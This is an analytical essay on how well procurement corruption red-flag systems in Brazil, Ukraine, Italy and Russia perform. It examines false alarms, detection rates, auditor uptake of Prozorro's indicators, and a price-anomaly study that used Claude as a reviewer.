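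The audit court of the state of Minas Gerais has published figures of the second kind. *O papel dos robôs na fiscalização preventiva das aquisições de bens* (Pimentel, 2025) describes how its auditors used Alice between April and December 2023. They first removed every check that did not match the court's own case law, the sort of adaptation the state firms lacked. When Alice flagged a tender, an auditor read the notice and wrote to the buyer only if the problem looked real. One town, for example, accepted challenges to its tender only in person. Another demanded proof that bidders owed no tax at all, although the law also accepts a certificate for firms whose debts are under control.

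The auditors handled 137 tenders this way. In 8% of cases the buyer had a valid justification for the clause, though some of these buyers had left the justification out of the notice. When the auditors confirmed a fault, the buyer corrected it 99% of the time. These are good results, but the 8% covers only the errors that remained after a human had checked the alerts. Pimentel doesn't say how many alerts the auditors discarded at the start, although she lists reducing incorrect alerts among the things that need work.

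More recent federal figures do not show how many alerts are false either. The Jornal Panorama Minas, a regional newspaper, reports that Alice analysed 118,069 purchases in 2024, of which 19,904 came from bodies that the CGU audits, and that the CGU began 206 preventive audits. It does not give the number of alerts. Borges and colleagues write that the CGU regularly reviews its checks and switches off the weakest, and that users trust Alice more now that it produces fewer false positives, but they give no false-positive rate from before or after the improvement. Judging by the four studies that Souto reviews, the federal audit court reports its results with Alice mostly in money, and none of those results is the share of alerts that were correct. Users of Arachne also complain of false positives.

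### Why Ukraine's rates look so good

Ukraine publishes much more, because every check appears in Prozorro. Kuts used these data to work out how often auditors found a violation once they had begun a check:

| Checks begun in | Checks | With a violation | Share | Begun because of an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,960 | 8,840 | 88.74% | 1,990 |
| 2021 | 10,380 | 8,100 | 77.96% | 1,030 |
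| 2022 | 11,920 | 7,870 | 66.06% | 169 |

In the first half of 2023 the violation rate was 70.11%. This rate covers all checks. As the last column shows, most of them began without an indicator, usually because auditors noticed something in Prozorro themselves. The rate therefore doesn't measure the indicators' precision, for which 70% would be very high. There is no separate violation rate for the checks that began with an indicator.

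In 2020, at least 44% of the checks that began with an indicator found a violation. There were 1,990 of these checks. Across all checks that year, auditors found nothing in 1,120. Even if all 1,120 had begun with an indicator, the other 870 indicator-based checks would still have found a violation. The true share could be anywhere from 44% to 100%. The same calculation gives no minimum for the two later years, because the checks that found nothing outnumber those that began with an indicator. The 2020 range covers only the flagged tenders that auditors chose to check, not everything the indicators flagged.

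The labels are not reliable either. In 2021 the audit service complained that many flagged tenders appeared in a separate analytical tool but not in its official account. When auditors picked a tender from that tool, they had to record it as their own discovery, so some of the checks in the "other" group began with an indicator.

The violation rate and the use of indicators fell together, but the data can't show whether auditors became worse at choosing cases once they stopped using the indicators. Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, the government rewrote the procurement rules several times, and the number of checks grew by a fifth over the two years. Any of these could have lowered the rate.

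The other problem is what auditors count as a violation. In 2022 the most common category was "other violations", which appeared in 43% of the checks that found anything. In 1,520 checks it was the only finding. Kuts read 30 such cases from the spring of 2023. In at least 12, the buyer had published the justification for the purchase on its website late or not at all. In at least seven, the buyer had entered the wrong product code, such as a general code for fuel instead of the specific one for petrol. At least five cases were more serious. They concerned a rule that gives bidders 24 hours to correct mistakes in their offers, and a buyer who misapplies it can change who wins.

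The more serious violations were rare. In 2022, auditors recorded an unjustified rejection of a bid in 61 checks, and a contract signed before or without the required procedure in nine. Kuts warns that auditors may have filed some unjustified rejections under a broader heading, so the true number may be higher. Even so, a high violation rate is a poor measure of how often auditors found something serious.

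The auditors had a much lower opinion of the indicators. In July 2022 the audit service wrote to the economy ministry and to Prozorro, the state company that runs the system, that buyers had abandoned an average of 70% of the purchases in its risk queue without formally closing them, so checking those purchases was useless. Some indicators also misfired because they ignored public holidays when counting deadlines and treated badly described building works as goods. Others needed the date the buyer chose the winner, which existed only inside a PDF or Word file.

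Prozorro rejected some of the blame, saying that the rules were changing too often in wartime for anyone to keep the algorithms up to date. Both sides may be right, and the complaint predates the new rules of 2024. Still, if the 70% figure is accurate, no more than three in ten entries in the queue were worth opening, in a year when two thirds of all checks found a violation.

### When a flag fires on almost everything

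Tenders with a single bidder have become normal in Ukraine. The country's Accounting Chamber examined its main competitive procedure, a wartime version of the open tender, and found that 146,600 of the 179,260 tenders run in 2025, or 81.78%, had one bidder. The European Commission regards any share above 20% as unsatisfactory. Twenty-one of the 27 EU countries also exceed that threshold, but their shares range from 22% to 56%.

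An indicator that fires this often can hardly help anyone choose among tenders. If 2% of the tenders are corrupt, as before, and all the corrupt ones have a single participant, which is the best case for the indicator, it flags every corrupt tender. But it also flags 81.4% of the clean ones, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.23, and 2.4% of the flagged tenders are corrupt, compared with 2% of all tenders. If the indicator had flagged 20% of all tenders, including every corrupt one, 10% of the flagged tenders would have been corrupt.

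The auditors would also have 146,600 flagged tenders to check. At their 2025 pace of nearly 11,000 checks a year, one year's flags would take them 13 years.

On these assumptions, every tender with two or more participants would be clean, so the indicator would be better at ruling out wrongdoing than at confirming it. In practice, it is unsafe to assume that such tenders are clean, because firms that rig bids often arrange for a partner to submit a losing offer.

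Two of the 11 new indicators that Prozorro had developed by 2023 flag purchases with one participant. The Accounting Chamber calls these purchases non-competitive in substance, and their frequency across the whole market is alarming. But the flag doesn't help distinguish one tender from another, because a lone bidder is unremarkable in most of the country. The average number of participants in 2025 was 1.69 for goods and 1.41 for services. The indicators would be more useful if the software compared each tender with others of its kind, since a lone bidder would be a reason to look closer in a market where five firms usually compete.

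### Three kinds of right

An auditor who calls an alert right may mean that the purchase broke a rule, cost the public money, or was corrupt. The same alert can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

Pimentel gives an example from Solaris, a second tool at the Minas Gerais court, which looks for luxury goods and for tenders that favour a brand. A town wanted to buy two new cars, and its description of one appeared to be copied from the specification sheet for a Volkswagen Polo Highline, including an engine that only Volkswagen makes. A Brazilian buyer may name a brand only with a technical justification, and the notice had none, so the alert correctly identified a breach. Someone would still have to price comparable cars to find out whether the town stood to lose money. To establish corruption, they would have to show that an official meant to favour a particular dealer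 and had not just copied the first specification sheet that came up.

An alert that auditors close as unfounded may still have pointed to a real problem. A tender with one bidder can follow every rule and still cost too much. In 2025 Ukrainian contracts came in only 2.62% below the buyers' estimates, compared with 5.44% the year before, and the Accounting Chamber takes this as another sign of weak competition. A corrupt official can also tell a friendly firm about a purchase months in advance and then run a tender that follows the rules. An auditor who checked the paperwork would close that alert as unfounded. In the CGU study, auditors found no fault within about a week for the 13 unfounded alerts, which does not prove that those tenders were clean.

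Each meaning has its own base rate, and so its own precision. If 600 of 1,000 alerts reveal a breach, 150 a loss and 30 corruption, the system's precision is 60%, 15% or 3%, depending on the meaning used. Nearly all the published rates count breaches. Ukraine counts any breach of procurement law, and Minas Gerais counted unlawful clauses. The CGU's founded alerts mainly involved inflated or unjustified prices and terms that restricted competition. These come closer to a loss of money, but Dantas and Martins describe them as practices that could make corruption easier, not as proof of it. Their 23.5% therefore doesn't show that Alice does better than the 12.5% in the opening example, because that example is about corruption, which none of these studies measured.

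The definition of a false alarm also affects how a system develops. The CGU switches off checks that perform badly. If it judges them by whether auditors can confirm an alert within a few days, it will keep the checks for faults visible in the documents. A check that pointed to real corruption would seem to produce false alarms if proving the corruption required bank records or a witness.

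## How much wrongdoing do the scores miss?

In the invented example of 100,000 tenders, the software flags 1,400 of the 2,000 corrupt ones. The other 600 are among the 88,800 unflagged tenders. An auditor who opened those files at random would have to read about 148 of them to find a corrupt one, and an office with thousands of unread alerts is unlikely to try. If the office examines only alerts, the 600 never enter its records, which will show 1,400 corrupt tenders, all flagged, and an apparent detection rate of 100%.

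This is the selective labels problem again, and it is why operators seldom know their detection rate. They can measure precision by investigating the alerts, but to count misses they also need auditors to examine unflagged tenders. Auditors could check a random sample, but a small one gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose they read 300 unflagged tenders and find two corrupt ones, which is about what they should expect here. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of misses is then about 70 to 2,100, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 40% to 95%. Even this range assumes that auditors recognise corruption when they read the file.

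### Tests against known cases

Researchers usually start instead from cases that someone has already uncovered. Ferwerda, Deleanu and Unger (2017), in *Corruption in Public Procurement*, compared 96 cases of detected corruption with 96 in which nobody had detected any. A balanced sample like this can show which red flags are more common in corrupt tenders, but it greatly overstates how often their alerts would be right in an audit office. Suppose a flag appears in 60% of corrupt tenders and 20% of clean ones. In the balanced sample, 75% of its alerts would be right. Among ordinary tenders, with 2% of them corrupt, about 6% would be. The 60% detection rate would change less, but it applies only to the kind of corruption that gets detected. A rigged tender that an official has kept looking normal is less likely to be among the 96 known cases, and may well be among the 96 supposedly clean ones.

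Court judgments are an even narrower source. They cover only a marginal part of the corruption that comes to light, and courts usually issue them many years after the crime (Gnaldi and Del Sarto, 2023, *Validating corruption risk measures*).

Decarolis and Giorgiantonio (2022), in *Corruption red flags in public procurement*, ran into this problem when they studied 12,786 roadwork contracts awarded by Italian municipalities and counties in seven regions between 2009 and 2015. Only 2% of the contracts went to firms involved in a case that ended in a conviction for procurement corruption. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio therefore counted a contract as risky if the police had ever investigated an owner or top manager of the winning firm for corruption, abuse of power, violations in public auctions or a related crime. By this measure, 15% of the contracts were risky.

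The measure is broad, because the investigation may have concerned a different contract and need not have led to a charge. But cases typically began when another firm made an allegation and the police spent a couple of weeks checking whether it was reasonable, so a firm that bribed an official without anyone complaining counts as clean.

Using the indicators that Italy's anti-corruption authority can already compute, a simple regression caught 31% of the contracts won by risky firms, and 23% of the contracts it flagged had gone to such firms. Two other standard methods did no better. A random pick would have been right about 15% of the time, so the regression helped a little. It also used the region, year and price range, so part of that improvement may not have come from the indicators. The paper's error counts don't quite fit these rates. They include 2,159 missed contracts, but if 15%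 of the 12,623 contracts in the regression went to risky firms, there were only about 1,900 to miss, so the 31% is best read as a rough figure.

In the main data, only one individual flag had a statistically significant link with risky firms, and only by the lenient 10% standard. This was the use of a scoring rule that weighs quality as well as price, which gives officials more room to favour a bidder. Negotiated procedures, which officials used for 78% of the contracts, and short bidding periods showed no clear link. Contracts awarded under an "urgency" clause went slightly less often to risky firms, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio suspect that corrupt officials avoid the best-known flags.

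Cost overruns and delays did even worse. Their correlations with police investigations were practically zero (0.001 and −0.013), and the data covered fewer than half of the contracts. An auditor who targeted late and over-budget road repairs would probably find more bad planning than wrongdoing.

For a second set of 3,553 contracts, the researchers used human readers and software to extract 20 more indicators from the tender documents, most of which the authority doesn't collect. The idea for one indicator came from a court case near Naples, in which bidders had to visit the worksite and deal with a particular official. He passed the names of interested firms to the Casalesi, a local clan of the Camorra, which could then dissuade them from bidding. No system can flag this scheme from data that leave out site visits. Yet adding the 20 indicators raised the regression's detection rate only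 from 26.1% to 26.3%.

A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, seemed to do far better, with a precision of 100% and a detection rate of 91% on the second set. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio note that such models tend to fit the data they were built from very well, so these figures are probably a poor guide to new tenders. On the larger set, which had fewer indicators, its detection rate was 45%.

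Any model that learns from official findings has a similar problem. *Preventing rather than punishing* (Gallego, Rivero and Martínez, 2021) predicts malfeasance in Colombia from features of the procedure and the municipality. If a model has learned to miss the same wrongdoing that investigators missed, testing it against their findings can't reveal this.

Bid rigging, where the corruption is collusion between firms, is a more promising target because the bids themselves can look odd. *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2019) trains models on statistical screens, which measure how the bids in a tender are distributed. A common screen is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. Bids of 100, 108, 117 and 131 have a coefficient of 10%. Bids of 100, 104, 105 and 105 have a coefficient of 2%, which might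 mean that three of the firms had agreed to lose.

Screens can also find cases that nobody has reported. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio mention a cartel of Swiss road builders that was first detected by a screen and convicted in court after hard evidence emerged. But a screen needs several bids to compare, so it can't help with the 82% of Ukraine's main competitive tenders that attract only one.

### Doing without known cases

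Gnaldi and Del Sarto tried to validate indicators without any list of corrupt contracts. They calculated 15 indicators for 7,900 Italian public bodies, using tenders published in 2017, and divided each indicator into four risk levels. Then they fitted an item response model, a method that examiners use to infer a pupil's ability from test answers. In its simplest form, each public body has a hidden level of risk, θ, and the model estimates how closely each indicator follows it:

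probability of risk level y or higher = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(aθ + b))

A large *a* means the indicator rises steeply with the hidden risk, and *b* reflects how common that risk level is. Gnaldi and Del Sarto settled on five θs, whereas one would be enough if all 15 indicators measured the same thing. Closed procedures, single bidding, scoring rules, excluded bids and changes after the award each formed a separate group. Bodies that relied more on closed procedures tended to use scoring rules less.

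So an average of all the indicators can hide a serious problem in one group, as Arachne's overall score could. But the study can't show that any of the groups reflects corruption. Bad management could also make contracts run late, cost more and need amending. Because the risk levels come mostly from quartiles, roughly a quarter of the bodies get the top risk level on many indicators, however little corruption there is.

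Goryunova, Baklanov and Ianovski (2021), in *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning*, started with about 1.36 million small Russian auctions from 2014 to 2018, 48% of which had only one bidder. They assumed that every auction with more than one bidder was fair, left the single-bidder auctions unlabelled, and asked how many of these could also be fair.

The reasoning is easier to see with an example. Suppose that auctions with a low bid from a busy firm make up 10% of the competitive auctions but only 5% of the single-bidder ones. Then at most half of the single-bidder auctions can be of the competitive kind, because otherwise there would be more low bids from busy firms among them. The method compares the two groups across all combinations of features, *x*, and takes the lowest ratio as the upper limit:

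α* = lowest value of [frequency of x among single-bidder auctions ÷ frequency of x among competitive auctions]

The limit came out at 46.14%, so at least 53.86% of the single-bidder auctions differed from the competitive ones.

In the most suspicious cluster, nearly every firm had bid exactly the maximum price. Some had never dealt with the buyer before, and others appeared only briefly and bid in fewer than five auctions. This pattern resembles a shell company set up to collect a contract, but it doesn't prove corruption, because an honest monopolist has no reason to bid below the maximum either. The data contain no confirmed corrupt auctions, so nobody can calculate a detection rate.

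The scores also miss some wrongdoing because they start from the assumption that auctions with two or more bidders are fair. An auction counts as fair even if the buyer registered a second firm to submit a losing bid. Goryunova and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is clearly false. Earlier research on Russian procurement auctions had found signs that officials leaked rivals' bids to a favoured firm in 16% of auctions with two or more bidders.

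### Four hundred food purchases

*Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, November 2026) did examine unflagged cases, though it looked for suspicious prices, not corruption. It used 16,103 food items from Prozorro, nearly all published during two weeks in September.

Their software first makes the items comparable. It converts the price of a 350-gram pack of sour cream into a price per kilogram, groups items by product code and unit, and splits the large groups by description. Then it measures how far each price is from the others in its group:

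z = (log price − median log price) ÷ the larger of (1.4826 × MAD) and 0.15

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme prices can't distort. The software flags an item if *z* is at least 4 or at most −4, and has further rules for extreme or isolated prices. In the current version, a second model, trained on reviewers' verdicts, ranks the flagged items by how likely a reviewer is to confirm them.

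To estimate the misses, Babarytskyi and colleagues drew a sample of 400 items, stratified by the flags from an earlier version of the software. A simple random sample would have contained very few bad prices, so they sampled flagged items much more heavily and used weights to correct for the oversampling. Each unflagged item in the sample represents about 60 in the full data.

| Group | Items | Reviewed | Confirmed | Estimated total, after weighting |
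|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 50 | 50 | 21 | 21 |
| Other flagged items | 577 | 100 | 32 | about 190 |
| Not flagged | 14,823 | 250 | 1 | about 60 |

The earlier version found roughly 210 of 270 items that deserved a check, a detection rate of 78%, but the estimate of what it missed is based entirely on a single item.

The reviewer was Claude, Anthropic's language model, working from written instructions. It confirmed an item if an auditor ought to examine the price, for instance because it was more than double or less than 0.4 times the typical price. Of the 54 confirmed items, 31 were data errors, such as butter at UAH 470 per gram. These matter to an auditor because an error can hide an inflated price, but most are presumably just typing mistakes.

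Here is how several methods did on these labels. Average precision scores the whole ranking and reaches its maximum of 1 when every confirmed item ranks above all the unconfirmed ones.

| Method | Precision | Detection rate | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices over three standard deviations from the average for the product class | 48.9% | 42.7% | 0.51 |
| Isolation Forest, a general anomaly detector | 41.3% | 71.1% | 0.40 |
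| Earlier version | 33.9% | 78.0% | 0.49 |
| Improved screening | 47.8% | 95.2% | 0.54 |
| Improved screening and learned ranking | 63.7% | 79.6% | 0.81 |
| The same, but with every extreme price flagged | 50.0% | 86.5% | 0.61 |

The learned ranking may be a large improvement for an auditor who starts at the top of the list. The detection rates are much less certain, because one confirmed item from the unflagged group accounts for 22% of the weighted total. A method that missed this item could score at most 78%, so the improved screening and the learned ranking must both have caught it. If the learned ranking had missed it, its detection rate would have been about 58%.

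### When a person checked the labels

The first author, who is not a professional auditor, then reviewed 80 of the items without seeing Claude's labels. The two agreed on 82% of the 78 items that both could judge. When they disagreed, the author was usually more suspicious, confirming 12 items that Claude had rejected and rejecting two that Claude had confirmed.

Six of those 12 were among the unflagged items. With the human verdicts substituted, seven unflagged items make up 65% of the weighted total. The earlier version flagged none of them, so its detection rate drops from 78% to about 35%. The average precision of the learned ranking falls from 0.81 to 0.48. Its lead over the simple three-standard-deviation rule shrinks to 0.09 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.30), so it may have no lead.

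The true figure could be lower still. The human checked only 36 of the 247 unflagged items that Claude could judge, and confirmed one in six. If that proportion held for all 14,823 unflagged items, the earlier version would have found less than 10% of the items worth checking.

There is good reason to think the human was too strict. Most of the 12 disputed items were products that the reference prices didn't fit, such as vanilla sugar next to ordinary sugar, or dry yeast next to fresh. The human applied the reference prices literally, while Claude allowed for the difference. But Claude wasn't a neutral judge, because it had also helped to design the detector and write the experiment's code. Babarytskyi and colleagues warn that the labels and the method may therefore share blind spots. Professional auditors would have to review the items to settle this, as the researchers recommend.

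### Showing reviewers the verdict

Claude reviewed the 400 items twice. In the first round, each card showed the software's decision and risk score, and the cards for the highest-risk group were in order of risk. For the second round, the researchers removed the verdicts, shuffled the cards and added neutral reference prices. Claude confirmed 52% of the items in the highest-risk group in the first round and 42% in the second. For the other flagged items, the figures were 37% and 32%.

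This could be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or judgment one has just seen. Babarytskyi and colleagues call the results consistent with anchoring but don't attribute the whole difference to it. The two rounds used different reference prices and took place in different sessions. Claude also confirmed four unflagged items in the first round and one in the second, although a reviewer who deferred to the software should have confirmed fewer in the first. Claude may just have been more willing to confirm items in that round. The gap in the top group, 52% against 42%, is five items.

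The possibility still matters because auditors normally see the alert before they open the file. If the alert makes them more inclined to find fault, the precision figures from audit offices are too high. A model retrained on the auditors' verdicts would also learn partly from its own earlier alerts. For this reason, the researchers plan to retrain their model only once or twice a year, after someone has examined the new verdicts.

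### Planting errors

A developer can also count misses by putting known errors into the data and seeing how many the software finds. Babarytskyi and colleagues altered 3% of the items in this way and repeated the test three times. These are the detection rates for food:

| Planted error | Three-standard-deviation rule | Improved screening | With learned ranking | With ranking and every extreme price |
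|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price doubled, tripled, halved or cut to 0.4 | 1% | 49% | 33% | 38% |
| Price changed by a factor of 5 or 10 | 18% | 79% | 68% | 74% |
| Wrong unit, a thousandfold error | 92% | 90% | 74% | 89% |
| Total for the whole lot entered as the unit price | 70% | 91% | 80% | 89% |

All the methods are best at finding absurd prices. None reliably finds a doubled price, though a corrupt supplier is much more likely to double a price than to multiply it by a thousand. The learned ranking, which did best on Claude's labels, missed two thirds of these moderate errors. It also missed a quarter of the unit errors, so the system now shows auditors every extreme price as a likely data error, regardless of its rank.

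Planting errors solves the problem of missing labels, because the researchers know where the errors are. They can therefore calculate exact detection rates for each type of error in the altered data. Precision is harder to measure, since any genuine bad price the software finds counts as a false alarm. The results may also overstate how well the screening works, because the researchers had tuned its thresholds on planted errors in the same food category. In agricultural products, which they had kept out of the tuning, the improved screening found 43% of the moderate errors.

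The test's main limitation is that developers can only plant errors they have thought of. All four types of planted error are wrong prices for goods sold by weight, volume or piece, so the test does not cover building works, services, or goods that have a fair-looking price but never arrive.

### Purchases outside the system

All these detection rates leave out purchases that the software never examines, and Ukraine has many of them. Its Accounting Chamber counted about 3.1 million public purchases in 2025, 88.35% of the total, that took place outside Prozorro's electronic procedures and without competition. They made up 27.70% of the expected value. Nearly all were direct contracts, for which the buyer picks a supplier.

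Most of these direct contracts are trivial purchases, as the gap between the two percentages might suggest, but larger contracts account for most of the money. The ministry's report included 2.7 million purchases below UAH 50,000, worth only UAH 21 billion in total. Even if every one of them was a direct contract, larger direct contracts came to at least UAH 236 billion.

The ministry left out about UAH 280 billion of defence purchases and UAH 192 billion of gas that one state-owned Naftogaz company bought from another without competition, although Prozorro holds information on both. Including them raises the total value of contracts signed for 2025 from UAH 906 billion to UAH 1,378 billion, so about a third of the money was missing from the official analysis.

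According to Kuts, Ukraine's procurement law lets auditors monitor only formal procedures, which excludes direct contracts and simplified purchases, though separate rules apply in wartime. Auditors may still come across such contracts in a general inspection. Of the lots that were eligible for monitoring, auditors checked only about 4% in 2020–2022.

These losses multiply. Suppose wrongdoing is spread in proportion to the money, so that 72% of it is in purchases that went through the electronic procedures. If the indicators flag 70% of those cases and auditors check one flagged purchase in ten, they will look at about 5% of all the wrongdoing, and they may not recognise it. The true share in electronic procedures is probably below 72%, since an official who wants to hide wrongdoing has good reason to prefer a direct contract.

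## Do auditors act on the scores?

In Ukraine, auditors relied less and less on the official indicators. Automatic indicators prompted about a fifth of the checks that the State Audit Service began in 2020, but only 1.42% of those it began in 2022. The auditors weren't working less, since the total number of checks rose by a fifth. Kuts took the figures from Prozorro, where auditors must record why they began each check:

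| Ground for the check | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' own findings in Prozorro | 6,730 (67.57%) | 8,230 (79.27%) | 11,200 (93.94%) |
| Automatic indicator | 1,990 (19.99%) | 1,030 (9.90%) | 169 (1.42%) |
| Public authorities and members of parliament | 916 (9.20%) | 899 (8.66%) | 511 (4.29%) |
| Civil society groups | 805 (8.08%) | 562 (5.41%) | 118 (0.99%) |
| Media reports | 93 (0.93%) | 18 (0.17%) | 6 (0.05%) |

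The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because a check can have more than one ground.

Auditors also opened fewer checks on the other outside grounds. Those that began with a civil society group fell by 85%, and those that began with a press report almost disappeared. So the auditors were choosing more of their cases themselves, or at least recording them that way, and not just turning away from software.

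The way auditors record their checks may explain a good part of the decline. A complaint from a business is not a legal ground for a check, so auditors who follow up a tip from a losing bidder have to record it as their own finding. Some firms have set up civil society organisations so that their complaints will count. Auditors also had to record a case as their own finding if they found the flag in an unofficial tool. Own findings rose by 1,500 between 2020 and 2021, while indicator-based checks fell by 960. If about two thirds of the additional own findings really started with a flag, there was no decline that year, but nobody knows the true proportion.

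### Two lists of flagged purchases

The unofficial tool was a web interface that a private company, Data Pass Analytics, had built for the audit service. The official queue was in the service's Prozorro account, and only a flag in this queue could be the legal ground for a check. When the service compared the two in November 2021, the web interface listed 19,223 purchases from January to October that had set off an indicator. The official queue listed 3,084, or 16% as many.

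The state company that runs Prozorro replied that its risk system was working normally and followed the finance ministry's procedure, and that it was not responsible for the web interface. It later told Kuts that the service had written to it three times in 2021, and that its staff had checked the settings each time and found no fault. They had also given the auditors a link to the underlying data so they could check for themselves.

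The company explained the gap by saying that the queue is constantly updated. This could account for most of it. The larger figure covers every purchase flagged in ten months, while the smaller one seems to cover only those in the queue at the time, so the two could differ sixfold without any error in the software. But the explanation didn't help an auditor who checked the queue after a purchase had left it.

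### Flags that disappeared

The audit service's letter of July 2022 contained a longer list of complaints. Some indicators came on when the buyer chose a winner and went off when the contract was final, so the auditors might have only a few days to react. For example, purchases in the queue on 17 May 2022 were gone by the next day. The auditors expected to find another purchase in the queue on the morning of 17 May, the day the buyer published its contract, but it wasn't there.

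Switching off a flag at signature may make sense if its purpose is to prevent a bad contract. But the law allows auditors to check a purchase until the contract expires. Kuts, Rusina and Shvadchak (2024), who want auditors to start earlier, report in *Public Procurement 2023* that more than 70% of checks in 2023 began after the buyer had signed. If auditors worked the same way in 2021 and 2022, many of the purchases they chose would already have lost their flags.

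The same switching rule probably explains why abandoned purchases made up about 70% of the queue. If a flag clears only when the buyer takes the next step, it never clears on an abandoned purchase. Suppose 100 purchases a week trigger an indicator, and buyers sign contracts for 95 of them within a week and abandon the other five. After 44 weeks the queue contains 95 live purchases and 220 abandoned ones, so abandoned purchases make up 70% of the queue even though buyers abandoned only 5% of the flagged purchases.

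The queue also included purchases that auditors had already checked, some that were too small for them to monitor, and some under appeal at the Antimonopoly Committee, which hears bidders' complaints. Auditors have to suspend monitoring during an appeal.

Some flags were also false, for example because an indicator ignored public holidays. If a buyer had five working days to publish a document and one weekday in that period was a holiday, publishing on the last permitted day would look a day late. These errors are small, but an auditor who has opened several such files has reason to doubt the next flag.

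The service wanted a queue of only competitive purchases. Each purchase would stay in it from the first flag until the contract was complete, unless the buyer cancelled it or the tender failed. This would have given auditors much more time. The abandoned purchases would have remained because nobody had formally cancelled them, but they would have made up a smaller share of a longer list.

### When the rules changed

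Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government let public bodies buy without the usual procedures. Kuts compares the period from 28 February to 18 October 2022 with the same months of 2021. In the four main procedures that auditors could monitor, the number of lots (a tender can have several) fell by roughly 80%, from about 221,700 to 43,100.

Competitive tendering returned on 19 October 2022 in a wartime version called "open bidding with features", which soon became the main competitive procedure. None of the indicators ran on it, because the finance ministry's list dated from October 2020, before the procedure existed. Six of the old indicators were for negotiated procedures and at least five for tenders published in English, and the new rules had neither. Several others relied on value thresholds that had changed. An indicator for an unusually high number of rejected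 bids still made sense, but it did not cover the new tenders either.

This is the most complete failure in the Ukrainian record, but it came too late to explain most of the decline. The new procedure was in place for only about the last ten weeks of 2022, and the share of indicator-based checks had already halved in 2021, before the invasion. That first drop came just after the company changed the indicators, their weights and the queue rules in late 2020, at the audit service's request. The timing suggests that the new queue was part of the problem, though the company says it found no fault in the queue.

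The earlier wartime rules probably did more damage in 2022. Indicator-based checks fell by 84% that year, and the number of new purchases that auditors could monitor fell by about as much. Auditors could still examine older contracts in force, which may be how they increased their total. Many of those contracts would no longer have had a flag.

### Who could repair the indicators?

The audit service used the indicators, and the Prozorro company, under the economy ministry, ran the software. The finance ministry set the list of indicators and the method by formal order. The government as a whole set the tender rules, which all the indicators depended on.

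In August the company replied to the July 2022 letter, blaming the changing rules and saying it was technically unable to list the purchases each indicator had flagged on a given date. Two weeks later the economy ministry replied, proposing to consider a review after martial law ended. The audit service had meanwhile drafted changes to the list and sent them to the finance ministry, but the draft predated the October rules and could not reflect them.

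By July 2023 the company had changed its mind and was calling for an urgent revision, with a simpler queue and fewer indicators, all for serious violations. The audit service told Kuts that it could not use its powers properly because of the state of the indicators.

The company wrote that the software did what the order required, and the service wrote that the result was useless. These accounts can both be true, because software can correctly follow a bad specification. The auditors knew which flags wasted their time but couldn't change the code. The company could change the code but regarded the order as its specification. The finance ministry could change the order but didn't run the software or work through the queue.

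Some repairs should have been possible without a new order. Adding public holidays to a calendar, for example, looks like a routine programming job. The company's point about unstable rules is stronger, since Kuts and colleagues report that the government amended the wartime procurement rules 14 times in 2023. Yet the company produced 11 new indicators covering all competitive procedures that same year, so the changing rules had not made the work impossible. One flags buyers who ignore a decision of the appeal body, and another flags buyers who lose an appeal and then name the same winner again.

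In 2023, anyone could see these new flags on a public website, but auditors could not officially use them as grounds for a check. The new indicators were not in the audit service's Prozorro account, and the ministry's order did not include them. The official indicators did not run on the main type of tender that year.

This evidence doesn't show how individual auditors felt about the queue. The letters come from institutions defending their own work, and the company admitted it had no clear data on why the share had fallen. Some auditors may have trusted their own judgement more. The law allowed this because it did not require auditors to examine any flagged purchase.

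### The work that follows a flag

A flag can also create more work than it saves. Even when a flag concerns a single deadline, auditors usually check the whole purchase against all the procurement rules, because the law does not specify when they may check only the flagged problem.

They also lacked easy access to the records they needed. In 2023 auditors had to go to the tax service's premises to use two of its databases. The audit service listed 20 state registers and databases that it wanted direct automated access to, including those for property, customs and court decisions. Work on "e-auditor", a system meant to support the audit service's decisions, had stopped.

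Better analytical software did not necessarily solve the problem, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *How to make better public procurement decisions with business intelligence*. Transparency International Ukraine offers a professional tool for Prozorro data that lets users design their own indicators and reports. It gave 300 licences to regulators, large buyers and other organisations, but its high hopes for the regulators and large buyers were largely disappointed. Using the tool well requires a data analyst who works with it continuously, and few public bodies can pay enough to keep one. A simpler public version, with ready-made dashboards, has more than 30,000 users a year.

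Trust was also a problem. Ukrainian government bodies are sceptical of data from non-governmental organisations, even when the figures come from the state's own system. Some users of the public version drew false conclusions because an indicator had a misleading name, and then stopped trusting their own analyses. An auditor could easily misread a flag in the official queue the same way.

Auditors can also be slow to use new powers that don't involve software. In May 2023 they gained the right to monitor direct contracts. By 6 August buyers had reported more than 691,000 such contracts, and auditors had begun 13 checks, including one on five packs of breadcrumbs worth UAH 65, possibly to try out the new procedure. By the end of the year there had been 916 checks, on contracts worth UAH 10 billion. Low use of a new tool in its first months is therefore weak evidence that auditors have rejected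 it. This caution doesn't apply to the official indicators, which auditors used for nearly 2,000 checks in 2020 and then largely stopped using.

### The revised list

The finance and economy ministries issued a joint order on updating the indicators in February 2024. The finance ministry's order with the new method, list and procedure followed on 27 September, more than 23 months after the wartime tenders began. It deals with some of the auditors' complaints better than others:

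| Complaint | Rules since September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Indicators did not run on the main wartime tenders | They cover wartime tenders, simplified purchases and reported direct contracts |
| Some flags disappeared at signature | The software calculates indicators until the contract ends, but events in Prozorro can still switch them off |
| The queue included purchases that auditors could not monitor | It covers only purchases within their powers |
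| Abandoned purchases filled the queue | No specific rule, though auditors should prefer recent purchases |
| Nobody repaired faulty indicators | Auditors report faults in writing, and Prozorro's administrator must confirm the repair in writing |

The last change lets the auditors go directly to the people who maintain the code. But the finance ministry's procedure sets no deadline for a repair, and the ministry still approves the list. If the government created another type of tender, the auditors might again have to wait for a new order.

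Without the extension to wartime tenders, the indicators would have covered almost no open tenders in 2025. According to the Accounting Chamber, buyers held 179,260 wartime open tenders that year and only 14 ordinary ones.

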